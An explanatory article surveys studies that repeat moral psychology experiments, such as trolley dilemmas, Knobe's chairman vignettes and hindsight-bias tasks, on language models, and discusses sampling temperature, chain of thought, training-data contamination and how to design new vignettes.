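# Moral Psychology Experiments Replicated on Large Language Models

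## The human experiments and what it means to repeat them on a language model

Moral psychology is the study of how people come to judge actions right or wrong. Much of its evidence comes from experiments in which participants read a vignette, a short written story about an action, and then judge the action. Their judgment, given as a yes or no or a number on a scale, is called the verdict. The reasons participants give for their verdicts are recorded as separate data, and psychologists have argued for decades about how reasons and verdicts are connected.

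Since about 2022, researchers have put the same vignettes to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these programs on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and usually train them further to answer users. Some researchers hope that the models could stand in for human participants. Others want to know what moral judgments people get when they ask a chatbot for advice. The experiments also raise for models an old question about people, which is whether thinking about a moral case changes the verdict or mostly supplies reasons for a verdict that was already there.

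### The trolley and the footbridge

The philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson developed the best-known vignettes from 1967 onwards. A runaway trolley is about to kill five workers. In the switch case, a bystander can divert it onto another track, where it will kill one worker. In the footbridge case, the only way to stop it is to push a large man off a bridge into its path, which will kill him. In sacrificial dilemmas, as psychologists call such stories, harming one person would save several others. The utilitarian verdict is the one that favours fewer deaths, whatever the motive.

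Most people accept diverting the trolley, but whether they also reject pushing the man, as textbooks say, depends on who is answering. The numbers of people killed and saved are the same in both cases. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports answers from 70,000 visitors to a website. Averaged over countries, 81% would divert the trolley and 51% would push the man. Acceptance of pushing seems to have risen over the last few decades, and the researchers estimate that a third of their participants were young, college-educated men, so the even split on pushing may not hold for the general population. In all 42 countries, though, participants endorsed diverting more often than pushing.

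The footbridge and switch cases differ in two ways. The man's death on the footbridge is the means of saving the five, whereas the worker's death on the side track is a foreseen side effect. Pushing the man also takes personal force, unlike throwing a switch. A third vignette, the loop case, helps separate the effects of the two. The bystander diverts the trolley onto a track where one worker's body stops it before it can reach the five. Nobody has to push anyone, but the death looks more like a means than in the switch case. Average support for the sacrifice was 72% in the loop case, so 9 of the 30 points between switch and footbridge appear without personal force. The split is rough, since many people find it hard to say whether the death in the loop case is intended or only foreseen.

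Researchers have also repeated two other kinds of experiment on models. One tests for moral dumbfounding, which is when people stand by a moral judgment after admitting they have no good reason for it. Psychologists look for it using stories about harmless taboo violations, such as a brother and sister who have sex once, in secret and with contraception. They disagree about how often dumbfounding really happens.

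Order effects come in two forms. A sequence-order effect occurs when the verdict on one vignette changes depending on which vignette came before it. For example, people who have just judged the footbridge case become less willing to divert the trolley. An option-order effect occurs when the verdict changes depending on the position or label of the answer options, such as whether "yes" or "no" comes first.

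### Two accounts of human judgment

Joshua Greene, a psychologist at Harvard, proposed that the switch and footbridge dilemmas prompt different kinds of thinking. In *An fMRI investigation of emotional engagement in moral judgment* (2001), he and his colleagues scanned people's brains while they judged moral dilemmas. The researchers argued that dilemmas differ in how strongly they engage emotion, and that this difference influences people's judgments. In a second scanning study, *The neural bases of cognitive conflict and control in moral judgment* (2004), Greene and colleagues examined difficult dilemmas in which saving more lives requires direct violence against someone. Brain regions associated with abstract reasoning and cognitive control were active when people resolved these dilemmas.

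The resulting dual-process theory holds that fast, automatic responses produce deontological verdicts and slow, controlled reasoning produces utilitarian ones. In a deontological verdict, a duty or a right forbids the act even if it would do more good than harm. In Harvard Magazine's *Joshua Greene studies the scientific basis for moral decision-making*, Greene compares the brain to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode.

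Kahane (2012) points out in *On the Wrong Track* that the theory makes two claims, one about the source of deontological verdicts and one about the source of utilitarian verdicts, and that evidence for one does not establish the other. If every moral verdict came from automatic processing, the claim about deontological verdicts would still be true. Both claims are also about causes, so someone may think at length about a deontological verdict without contradicting the theory, as long as the thinking did not produce the verdict. This matters for language models, which can write pages of reasoning around a verdict.

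Researchers can test the second claim by interfering with deliberation. Greene and colleagues had 82 people do a digit-search task while judging dilemmas. The task slowed utilitarian verdicts by an average of 0.75 seconds and did not change the speed of deontological ones. It did not make utilitarian verdicts less frequent, although the theory had led the researchers to expect that it would. *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (2016), which reviews this work, lists later studies that did find fewer utilitarian verdicts under cognitive load. Whether load has this effect was still in dispute when *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* appeared in 2025.

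Jonathan Haidt's social intuitionist model, presented in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001), gives reasoning a smaller part. In this model, a quick intuition causes the moral verdict, and reasoning comes afterwards, if somebody asks for it. The person reasons more like a lawyer defending a client than like the judge weighing evidence that earlier theories described. Part of Haidt's evidence came from interviews in Brazil and the United States about offensive but harmless acts, such as eating one's dead pet dog. Most participants said that nobody was hurt but still usually called the acts wrong. How much it would bother them to watch the acts predicted their verdicts better than anything they said about harm.

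Haidt also warned against inferring that a belief causes a moral verdict because the two are correlated. An earlier team had found that people who thought life begins at conception generally opposed abortion, and had concluded that the belief explained the verdict. The correlation is equally consistent with people having a gut feeling against abortion first and then adopting the belief to support it. Greene, in a chapter that draws on Haidt's work, describes an experiment in which people chose among identical items. They tended to pick from the right-hand side of the display, and then explained the choice by features of the item. Giving reasons for a verdict that those reasons did not produce is rationalization, and it may not be detectable from the wording of the reasons.

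Haidt allowed that reasoning can change a verdict, mostly when one person's arguments trigger new intuitions in another. More rarely, a person may change a verdict alone, either by reasoning to a conclusion that overrides a weak first intuition or by looking at the case from another side and having a second intuition that conflicts with the first. He offered this account as a plausible alternative to the older theories and did not claim to have established it.

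Greene and Haidt agree that people refuse to push the man because of a fast response they may be unable to justify. But Greene holds that utilitarian judgments usually come from further thought, while Haidt holds that further thought rarely produces a judgment at all.

### How a language model produces an answer

The prompt is the text that a researcher sends to a model. In a replication, it contains the vignette, a question and usually an instruction about the form of the answer. The model computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The software picks one token and adds it to the text, and the process repeats until the answer is complete.

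Sampling means picking the token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. If a token has probability *p* at temperature 1, its probability at temperature *T* is proportional to *p*^(1/*T*). Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 and "no" 0.2 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, the chance of a "yes" rises to 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 94%. At temperature 2, it falls to about 67%. Near zero, the model answers "yes" almost every time. Because the percentage of "yes" answers can change this much with the same model and vignette, it means little without the temperature.

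There is also no single natural temperature setting. Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, repeated eight human studies on four models. They raised the temperature of OpenAI's GPT-4 from its default of 1 to 1.2 because its answers hardly varied at the default. The temperature was 0.95 for Google's Gemini Pro and 0.85 for the other two models. They chose these values after a few trial runs and found that the same temperature did not seem to have the same effect on different models.

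In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues describe a model as a function without memory, which takes in a prompt and returns an answer. A chatbot appears to remember because its software sends the earlier conversation along with each new message. A researcher can therefore present the footbridge dilemma to a model as new in a hundred separate conversations, whereas a human participant can encounter it for the first time only once. To look for a sequence-order effect, the researcher puts both vignettes into the same conversation.

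A hundred conversations with a language model are not equivalent to a hundred human participants, because repeated runs of one prompt differ through random sampling, while people disagree because they have different convictions and have lived different lives. In *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) sampled each prompt 20 times from GPT-4 and five times from Claude-2, and called the results simulated participants.

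After its first training, a model only continues text, and may follow a question with more questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant with preferred ways of answering. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's answers and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like those that score well. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has added a step in which the model criticises and revises its own answers against a written list of principles, and is then trained on the revisions. A model's verdict on the footbridge case can therefore reflect both what people have written about trolley problems and a company's decisions about how its product should talk about killing.

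A chain of thought is step-by-step reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Because the model computes each new token from all the text so far, the written steps become part of the input to the answer. This can help a great deal with arithmetic. In an early experiment that van Duijn and colleagues describe, showing a model worked examples with intermediate steps raised its score on a set of mathematical word problems from 16% to 47%. At first, researchers had to prompt models for these steps. Developers now train reasoning models to write a chain of thought unasked, and many models have a thinking mode that makes them write one before they answer. A researcher can therefore give the same model the footbridge case with and without written reasoning and compare the verdicts.

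### If the quick answer stood for intuition

One could treat a model's answer without a chain of thought as its intuition and the chain of thought as its deliberation. If Greene's theory carried over on those terms, a model that answers at once should mostly refuse to push the man, and written reasoning should make it favour pushing more often. Reasoning should change verdicts less in the switch case, because the immediate answer would already tend to favour pulling the switch. The gap between the two cases would therefore shrink with thinking mode on.

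If Haidt's account also applies to language models, a model's verdict should be much the same with or without a chain of thought, and the chain of thought should read like a defense of that verdict. Refuting the reasons in it should seldom change the verdict, and arguments from another party should change the verdict more often than the model's own reasoning does.

Neither outcome would settle the disagreement between them. Haidt allows for private changes of mind, so some shift towards utilitarian verdicts is compatible with his account. An unchanged verdict could come from genuine reasoning that happened to reach the same conclusion as the quick answer.

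The analogy may also fail because Greene's theory describes emotion and control competing in a brain, with evidence from different brain regions, while in a language model one network with the same weights (the numbers fixed in training) can write both the one-word answer and the long chain of thought. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, accept the comparison between people and models but reject the idea of two separate systems. They propose that in people too, a single pattern-completing network produces both fast judgment, which is an immediate answer or a short chain of thought, and slow judgment, which is a long one. On this view, deliberation is a learned habit for settling a conflict between likely answers. This is a theoretical proposal about people, and the scanning studies alone can't show whether it is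 right.

A model's quick answer may also reflect deliberation that other people have already done. Its training text probably includes decades of philosophy about trolley problems, and post-training may have taught it a particular position on such cases. Someone who has taught ethics for thirty years can likewise answer the footbridge question in a second without relying on gut feeling.

Long reasoning is not necessarily impartial either. Leibo and colleagues discuss experiments in which people read a table of figures about gun control. At first glance, the figures seem to support a wrong conclusion. People who like that conclusion may do the correct calculation and then find reasons to dismiss the result. Skill with numbers can make this easier. If a chain of thought works in the same way, thinking mode would give a model more room to defend its first answer, and what looks like deliberation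 would be the process that Haidt described.

Giving a person a digit-search task also differs in practice from turning off a model's thinking mode. The task interferes with the person's deliberation, while turning off thinking mode may put the model into a style of answering that its developer trained separately, so the model's two modes can differ in more than the amount of reasoning. For these reasons, the analogy is more useful for suggesting experiments than for interpreting them. Researchers can test whether a chain of thought changes a model's verdict without deciding whether the quick answer counts as intuition.

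### Same answer, same effect, same process

A model's results can resemble human results in three ways. The model may give the same average answer as people. It may show the same effect, meaning its answer moves in the same direction when the researcher changes the same feature of the story. Or it may reach its answers by the same process. The table compares the human averages from Awad and colleagues with those of two invented models.

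| | Would divert | Would push | Average of the two | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 81% | 51% | 66% | 30 points |
| Model A (invented) | 66% | 66% | 66% | 0 points |
| Model B (invented) | 55% | 25% | 40% | 30 points |

Model A matches the human average exactly but does not respond to the distinction the experiment tests. Model B endorses sacrifice far less but shows the full human effect. Somewhat like Model B, participants in China and Japan endorsed sacrifice less than participants in the United States but ranked the cases in the same order. Awad and colleagues take this shared order as a reason to look for basic cognitive processes behind it. This inference is much weaker for a model, because its training text probably contains many reports of the same order.

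New stories reduce the problem. Fränken and colleagues built vignettes in which, for example, an architect renovates a park and temporarily deprives the neighbours of it. They varied whether the harm was a means or a side effect, and whether it would have happened anyway. People and both models rated the act less permissible when the harm was a means, and also when it was avoidable. Whether the agent acted or failed to prevent the harm made no clear difference to the ratings of people or models. The models date from 2023, and GPT-4 wrote the story material it later judged. Still, the design shows that to claim the same effect in people and a model, a researcher has to change one feature of the story, keep the rest the same, and test both in this way.

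Researchers usually measure the size of an effect on ratings with Cohen's *d*, the difference between two average answers divided by the standard deviation of the answers (their spread). Suppose people rate diverting the trolley 5.0 on a seven-point scale of acceptability and pushing the man 3.5, with a standard deviation of 1.5 in both cases. Then *d* = (5.0 − 3.5) / 1.5 = 1.0. By Cohen's rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, so this is a large effect. If a model's averages are 5.0 and 4.4, with a standard deviation of 0.2, its *d* is 0.6 / 0.2 = 3.0. The model's effect size is three times the human one, although its average ratings differ by less than half as many points.

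Almeida and colleagues found that effects present in people tended to be larger in their four models, partly because the models' answers varied less. The researcher chooses the temperature, which affects the spread of a model's answers and therefore its effect size. Reporting the difference in points and the spread separately, alongside *d*, is safer.

Evidence about process is the hardest to get. *Moral judgment as information processing* (Guglielmo, 2015), a review of the human research, separates the question of which information guides a moral judgment from the question of what kind of process turns that information into a verdict. Psychologists often conflate the two. If people and a model both distinguish harm used as a means from harm caused as a side effect, that answers only the first question. It doesn't show whether they reached their verdicts by emotion, by reasoning or, in the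 model's case, by recalling a similar text.

A model's failure on a test is just as easy to misread. Van Duijn and colleagues borrow from linguistics the distinction between competence, an underlying capacity, and performance, how that capacity is used on a particular occasion. A model may fail because it doesn't follow the required answer format, much as a child may fail because of how the question is worded. Human participants also often get instructions and practice trials that a model does not.

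The same textbook sorts the evidence about what goes on inside a model into three levels. At the behavioural level, the researcher gives the test and scores the answers. At the representational level, the researcher checks whether the model's internal activity encodes the relevant distinction, usually by training a small classifier to detect it. For the footbridge case, the researcher could test whether the classifier can tell from the activity alone that the death is a means. At the mechanistic level, the researcher alters the internal activity and checks whether the verdict changes. Mechanistic evidence is the strongest, because a model may encode a distinction without using it. But gathering it requires access to the model's weights, which most companies don't release, so outside researchers have done this work mostly on small models and narrow tasks.

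## Choosing an effect and writing the vignettes

Most researchers can see only a model's answers, so their conclusions depend heavily on which human experiment they repeat and how they word the stories. If the human result was a fluke, a model that fails to show it may look less human than it is. A model may also look more human than it is when the vignette is famous, because its training data probably included the story and the verdict most people give.

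### What makes a human effect worth testing

The effect should have held up when other psychologists repeated the experiment. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2023), in *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model*, list original findings next to those of Many Labs 2, a large project that reran published psychology studies. In one original study, people who read a description of a natural event as orderly were more willing to pursue their goals than people who read a description of it as random (*d* = 0.49). Many Labs 2 found no difference (*d* = −0.02). A language model that shows no effect here matches the better human evidence, even though it does not reproduce the original result. The gap between the switch and footbridge cases also shrank when the experiment was repeated, from 2.50 to 1.35, but it is still one of the largest on the list.

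A good effect also needs a controlled contrast, meaning two stories that differ in one feature. The philosopher Joshua Knobe wrote a well-known pair. In one story, a company chairman hears that a new programme will raise profits and also harm the environment. He answers that he doesn't care about the environment and starts the programme. In the other, the programme helps the environment instead. Of the people who read about the harm, 82% said the chairman brought it about intentionally, compared with 23% of those who read about the help. The stories differ by little more than one word, so their length, style or subject can't explain the gap.

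The researcher needs the original wording and the individual human answers, since a published average doesn't show how much people disagreed. Almeida and colleagues chose their eight experiments partly because the materials and data were available. They also wanted studies that could show whether models answer much as ordinary people do or follow some logic of their own. They admit they had no systematic rule for choosing. A hand-picked set may favour effects the researcher expects to find. Park and colleagues reduced this risk by starting from all 28 studies in Many Labs 2. They removed the ones that would not work with a text-only model, such as those with pictures or handwriting, and kept 14.

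*Language Model Moral Competence*, MINT Lab's overview of moral tests given to language models, lists questionnaires about moral values, a test of moral development in six languages, trolley problems in 107 languages, self-driving car dilemmas put to 52 models, and more than 10,000 personal disputes from Reddit. The kind of test matters because a model's stated values are a poor guide to how it will judge a vignette. In one study that the overview describes, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 answered a questionnaire about abstract values and then judged concrete stories about the same values. The questionnaire answers accounted for 1% to 10% of the variation in the verdicts, compared with 17% to 38% in people.

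### When every answer is the same

Park and colleagues ran their 14 studies on text-davinci-003, an early OpenAI model, about 1,000 times each at a temperature of 1, but could analyse only eight of them. The model reproduced three of the eight original results (37.5%) and three of the eight Many Labs 2 results, though not the same three. Many Labs 2 had reproduced only four of these eight original results in people, so the model did only slightly worse than the human replication.

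Some effects were much larger in the model than in people. People tend to find a cheaper gift more generous if it is expensive for its kind; the effect size was 0.78 in Many Labs 2 and 9.25 in the model. In another study, people thought a teacher slightly more likely to call on them if they had come to class unprepared (*d* = 0.18), while the model showed a strong effect in the opposite direction (*d* = −2.49).

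In the other six studies, including the trolley study and Knobe's chairman, the model gave the same answer on all or nearly all of its runs. Park and colleagues call this the "correct answer" effect, because the model answered debatable questions as if they had one right answer. Cohen's *d* is undefined when the answers don't vary, so it can't distinguish a model that shows the human contrast in its most extreme form from one that shows no contrast. The first always accepts diverting the trolley and always rejects pushing the man, while the second always accepts both. Percentages are enough to tell them apart.

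Unanimous answers can also depend on something trivial, such as the order of the answer options. The same model called itself a political conservative in 99.6% of runs, but a liberal in 99.3% when the options were reversed. Almeida and colleagues found that three later models, GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Meta's Llama 2, called themselves moderates every time, in either order. The reversal seems to have been a quirk of the older model, although the lack of variation persisted in the later ones.

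### Eight effects on four models

The lack of variation in models' answers can exaggerate an effect that replicates, as it did with Knobe's chairman. In the experiments by Almeida and colleagues, GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Google's Gemini Pro called the harm intentional and the help unintentional on every run, a gap of 100 points compared with 59 in humans. Llama 2 showed a smaller difference in the same direction.

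A study of deception gave a similar result. Participants read, for example, about a doctor who wants a dying woman to believe that her son is well. The doctor's motive is laziness in one version and kindness in another. In a third, the truth would kill a woman who could otherwise recover. Most people call the first deception forbidden, the second permissible and the third obligatory. Across nine such stories, GPT-4's average answers correlated with people's at 0.96, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relation. But in six of the nine, GPT-4 gave the same answer on every run, whereas 10% to 40% of people departed from the expected answer. It was also less likely than people to call a lie obligatory, and the researchers suspect that OpenAI may have trained it this way. Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 mostly wrote long replies instead of choosing an option, so the researchers left them out of the comparison.

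The models came closest to the human spread of answers in a study about breaking rules. The stories varied in whether someone violated the text of a rule, its purpose, or both, and in whether the purpose was morally good or bad. People are much more likely to say that someone broke a rule by violating its purpose if that purpose was good, and all four models showed the same pattern. GPT-4's answers had a correlation of 0.92 with people's. There was still a sign that GPT-4 reached its answers by a different process, because disapproval of the character's conduct statistically accounted for the whole effect of good and bad purposes in people's answers but only part of it in GPT-4's.

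On a questionnaire about moral values, GPT-4's and Claude 2.1's answers also correlated well with people's across items, at 0.82 and 0.85. All four models gave loyalty less weight than people did, and all but Llama 2 gave purity clearly less weight.

Two experiments tested hindsight bias. Compared with people who learn that nothing bad came of a risky act, people who learn that it ended badly rate the bad outcome as more likely and the person who took the risk as more negligent. The largest effect size in humans was 0.83, while those for GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 ranged from 1.43 to 5.97. Gemini Pro showed the bias only in its probability estimates, but it gave just 28 valid answers in 100 attempts.

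When people see both outcomes side by side, most of the bias disappears, although they still assign more blame and punishment after the bad outcome. GPT-4 followed this pattern. Claude 2.1's bias shrank on several questions but stayed large, and Llama 2's mostly grew. Llama 2's average answers still correlated with people's at 0.82, so a model's answers can correlate highly with people's even when its bias changes in the opposite direction.

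People and models differed most in a study of consent. In its vignettes, a character agrees to a medical procedure, sex or a police search. The character either thinks the decision through, could do so but doesn't bother, or is unable to. People rated consent as slightly more valid when the character didn't bother to think than when the character did (6.38 against 5.98 on a seven-point scale). The models that gave usable answers rated it as less valid, which fits the standard view in law and medical ethics that consent counts only if the person decides autonomously.

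The last study concerned causation. Billy enters a room he was ordered to stay out of, Suzy enters with permission, and a motion detector goes off. If it takes two people to set off the detector, people blame Billy more for the alarm than they would if he had been allowed in. All four models did too. If one person is enough, people regard Billy as less of a cause than if he had been allowed in, presumably because the alarm would have sounded without him. Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 leaned the same way, though too weakly to be sure. GPT-4 and Gemini Pro still rated him as more of a cause. GPT-4 had the highest overall correlation with people of the four models, at 0.68, even though it missed this reversal.

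These models are old, so the figures don't describe current ones, but the experiments are still useful for deciding what to test. The consent and causation studies were informative because people's answers differ from what a textbook or a simple rule ("rule-breakers are to blame") would predict. When people give the obvious answer, a model can match it for many reasons.

### Adding emotion or context to a story

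More recent studies start from existing dilemmas and add a phrase or two. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (Saim and Jiang, 2026) used short first-person accounts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. In one, a parent has cut their teenage daughter off from the internet. GPT-5.1 rewrote each account twice, once to add a positive emotion such as relief and once to add a negative one such as sadness. Seven models then rated the original and both rewrites for acceptability from 1 to 7.

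Positive emotions generally raised the ratings and negative ones lowered them. The shifts were largest in Qwen-3-8B, a small model, at +1.21 and −1.15 points. In GPT-5.1 they were only +0.12 and −0.24. Ratings shifted more in the small versions of Llama and Qwen than in the larger ones.

Saim and Jiang also used matched groups of four claims, two reasonable and two unreasonable. For example, it is reasonable to expect a boyfriend to pay for dinner because it is an anniversary, but not because you cheated on him. After they added a negative emotion, Llama-3.1-8B rated the unreasonable claims above the reasonable ones in 20% of groups, and GPT-5.1 did so in 3%.

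The emotion in this experiment belongs to the person in the story, so the experiment does not test how mood affects judgment. In human studies of that effect, the person judging feels the emotion. A character's emotion can be relevant to the verdict, because someone who does a questionable thing with remorse has at least noticed the problem. Remorse raised the models' ratings, although it is a negative emotion, and relief tended to lower them.

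The human comparison is also small. Four people rated 100 of the accounts, and their average ratings rose by 0.20 with positive emotions and 0.25 with negative ones. One of the four showed the same pattern as most models. The study gives good evidence that a few added words can greatly change small models' ratings, but weak evidence about whether people's ratings would stay the same.

In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) added details to moral dilemmas that past research had linked to moral judgment in people. In one dilemma, a gang has taken hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. Some versions state the benefits of breaking the moral rule, others vividly describe the victims' suffering, and others make the victims the reader's family instead of strangers. GPT-4o wrote the variations, and the researchers checked them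 by hand. They asked 22 models about each version 60 times, varying the form of the question and the order of the options so that neither could explain the result.

In the original dilemmas, 19 of the 22 models usually kept to the rule. The additions moved nearly all the models towards breaking it, in most cases by 5 to 15 percentage points. A survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas found shifts of a similar size, but the additions ranked differently. People moved most when the victims were family (12 points) and least when the story spelled out the benefits (8 points), the addition that moved the models most on average.

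A model could also agree with people about the original dilemmas without changing its verdicts where they did. GPT-4o-mini agreed with the human majority on 65% of the originals. OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B, a much weaker model, agreed on only 35%, yet its shifts followed the human ones more closely for two of the three kinds of addition. These comparisons are rough because there were only 20 dilemmas.

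### Stories the model already knows

*Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) compares testing a model on published vignettes to giving students an exam made up of their old homework questions. The students may do well because they understand the subject or because they remember the answers.

A model could recall the usual verdict on a particular story, or it could recall the research finding, for example that people accept diverting the trolley more readily than pushing the man. A model that has learned the finding could reproduce the human pattern even in a story with new characters. In a 2026 *Nature* paper, Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and others use the term "facsimile problem" for the general difficulty that a model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it.

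The simplest precaution is to describe a famous case without naming it, since the words "trolley problem" may be enough to trigger a trained default response. A researcher can also keep the structure of the case and change the setting. *R.U.Psycho?* (2025), which describes software for running psychological tests on models, includes a version of the trolley problem about an aeroplane crash. Changing the setting makes it harder for a model to match the text word for word, but is less effective against recall of the finding, because a choice between one death and five is easy to recognise in any setting.

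Rewriting a story can also introduce errors. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) used a model to rewrite dilemmas from the same Reddit forum, and two reviewers checked 100 of the rewrites. Both agreed that all 100 kept the central moral conflict, but only 94% passed every check, which also covered unintended changes and natural wording. This kind of review takes little effort, and without it a changed verdict may reflect a mistake in the rewriting.

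#### New stories from a causal template

Fränken and colleagues generated new dilemmas from a diagram of causes and effects. When the harm is a means, the action causes the harm, which brings about the good. When the harm is a side effect, the action causes the good and the harm separately. They also varied whether the harm would have happened anyway and whether the character acts or fails to stop someone else. GPT-4 filled in the details, and a program joined the pieces into complete stories. Fifty situations with eight versions each gave 400 dilemmas.

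When the model wrote the means and side-effect versions together, it did not reliably keep them distinct, and this was the most important distinction in the vignettes. The researchers therefore generated the versions separately and supervised that step. They asked 80 people to rate how good or bad the outcomes were, to make sure that mild harms were paired with mild benefits. The main experiment used only mild harms because earlier work had suggested that a severe harm would mask the effects of everything else.

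One hundred people then judged 80 of the dilemmas. Avoidability lowered their ratings by 0.24 and harm as a means by only 0.09, both small effects. Acting and failing to act differed by 0.08, in the opposite direction to what the researchers had predicted. This may be because in the unusual omissions here, the character fails to stop a colleague rather than standing by while a trolley rolls on. Readers may also have assumed that someone else would renovate the park if the architect did not, which would make avoidable and unavoidable harm harder to tell apart.

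GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 showed the same two effects as people, and since the stories were new, the models can't have been repeating memorized verdicts on them. But the version in which the harm is a means contains the phrase "as a means to", and the examples include a statement that the character faces a moral dilemma. A model could respond to those words without working out what causes what. It would be better to show the distinction through the order of events and leave the label out.

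#### Small changes that reverse the meaning

Another approach is to change a vignette's meaning while keeping nearly all of its words. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) did this to 30 short descriptions of good and bad behaviour. The descriptions came from a set on which an earlier team had reported a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's ratings and people's. In the 2025 study, 374 participants rated either the original or the reworded descriptions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and four models rated both. The table gives some of the average ratings before and after the rewording.

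| Original behaviour | Reworded behaviour | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | Cutting it off to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully convicted prisoners | Campaigning to free rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Taking a shortcut in a marathon in order to win | Running on the course in order to win | −2.51 → 1.22 | −3.80 → −3.90 |
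| Setting traps to kill stray cats | Setting traps to kill rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

Across all 30 items, the human ratings moved by an average of 2.20 points, compared with 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.75 for GPT-3.5 and 1.18 for Llama 3.1 70B. The fourth model, Centaur, is that Llama model further trained on about 10 million human answers from psychology experiments. Its ratings moved by 1.25 points, so the extra training made almost no difference. Every model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or higher on the original items, but only at 0.46 to 0.64 on the reworded ones.

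Some of the rewordings are very odd. In one, a man stops his wife from interacting with aliens, and in another, someone closes a lift door on an elderly mosquito. People disagreed more about many of these items than about the originals, so an average near zero may combine different readings of the sentence. A model may also have taken "shave" for a misprint of "shame", although the instructions said that strange wording was not an error. Neither possibility explains GPT-4o-mini's rating of the marathon item, which was close to the lowest possible even though the reworded sentence describes an honest runner. Schröder and colleagues conclude that models generalise by similarity of wording, not meaning. That seems right for GPT-4o-mini on these items. Llama's and Centaur's ratings moved about half as far as people's did, which suggests something in between. The study included no reasoning models.

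*Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* reports contrary evidence. The researchers wrote new stories about rule-breaking that were not online when the models' training ended. The models' judgments tracked people's on the new stories, even where people's answers differed unexpectedly from their answers to the old ones. A model that could only repeat what it had read about the old stories would not have matched that change.

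The two results are easier to reconcile than they look. The new rule stories stayed close to the old ones in content (a restaurant bans dogs in both), and the ordinary reading of the words was correct, whereas Schröder and colleagues deliberately made the familiar reading wrong. A model can be good at carrying a judgment over to a similar case and still respond to a familiar-looking sentence as if it had its usual meaning.

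#### Facts that the story does not point out

Vignettes usually contain only the facts that matter for the verdict. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) argue in *Discerning What Matters* that this does much of the moral reasoning for the respondent, who in real life would have to notice which facts matter. They had six models and a group of lay people list the morally relevant features of a story, weigh them, give reasons, reach a conclusion and say what else they would want to know. Other people then compared pairs of answers without judging the verdicts.

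The first experiment took its stories from published collections, and no model did significantly worse than the lay people on any of the five tasks. GPT-4o did best at picking out the relevant features. Its advantage of 0.33 on the study's scale means it would win about 58% of comparisons with a lay answer.

The second experiment used 12 new stories based on unpublished material, with morally loaded language removed and the relevant facts surrounded by irrelevant ones. This time, three of the six models did worse than lay people at finding the relevant features. Claude 3.7 Sonnet would win about 41% of comparisons, Gemini 1.5 Flash 45% and DeepSeek's model 47%. GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1 and Llama 3.3 did about as well as lay people. Differences in giving reasons and reaching a conclusion were not significant. Professional philosophers did no better than lay people on any task, which casts some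 doubt on whether the comparisons measure moral skill.

Kilov and colleagues raise the possibility that the models did worse on the new stories because they couldn't rely on recall of published ones. But the new stories also had more irrelevant detail and were less loaded, so the experiment can't show whether the models struggled because the material was unfamiliar or because the facts were harder to find. Separating these causes would require new stories with the facts laid out plainly and old ones with the facts buried. The human answers also had an advantage, because the researchers picked the best of several for each story but used each model's first answer. They did this in both experiments, so it doesn't explain why the models did worse in the second. GPT-4o helped rewrite the new stories, which may have made them easier for it.

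The published collections in the first experiment included the vignettes that Fränken and colleagues had generated from their template. These vignettes were new in 2023, but they had been published by the time of the later study and were a possible source of contamination. A template is valuable partly because it can produce new vignettes to replace published ones.

### Changing one feature of the footbridge case

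In the footbridge case, for example, a researcher could vary whether the large man would survive if nobody pushed him. This is a good feature to vary because people are more accepting of harm that would have happened anyway, so the researcher knows which way the model's judgments would shift if they followed the human pattern.

Both versions keep the trolley, the five workers, the bridge and the push. Both add that the man has swallowed poison and that an ambulance is on its way with the only antidote. It will arrive in time to save him in one version but too late in the other, where he will die within the hour whatever happens. The stories differ by two or three words, and in both, pushing the man would save the five.

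A model that repeats the usual footbridge verdict should give the same answer to both versions, since both keep nearly all the familiar wording. If it approves of pushing in 20% of runs when the ambulance arrives in time, it should approve in about 20% when the ambulance is late. A model sensitive to whether the death was avoidable should approve more often in the late version, say in 50% of runs.

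A second pair of stories has no trolley. Five workers are trapped in a room filling with gas, and the only way to stop the pump is to shove a man into its machinery, killing him. As in the first pair, the man has swallowed poison, and an ambulance will arrive either in time to save him or too late. The table shows the percentage of runs in which each explanation predicts the model will approve of the killing. The percentages are invented.

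| Explanation | Footbridge: in time → too late | Gas pump: in time → too late |
|---|---|---|
| The model recalls a verdict on the footbridge story | 20% → 20% | No clear prediction |
| The model is sensitive to avoidability, but the famous story overrides it | 20% → 20% | 20% → 50% |
| The model is sensitive to avoidability in both stories | 20% → 50% | 20% → 50% |

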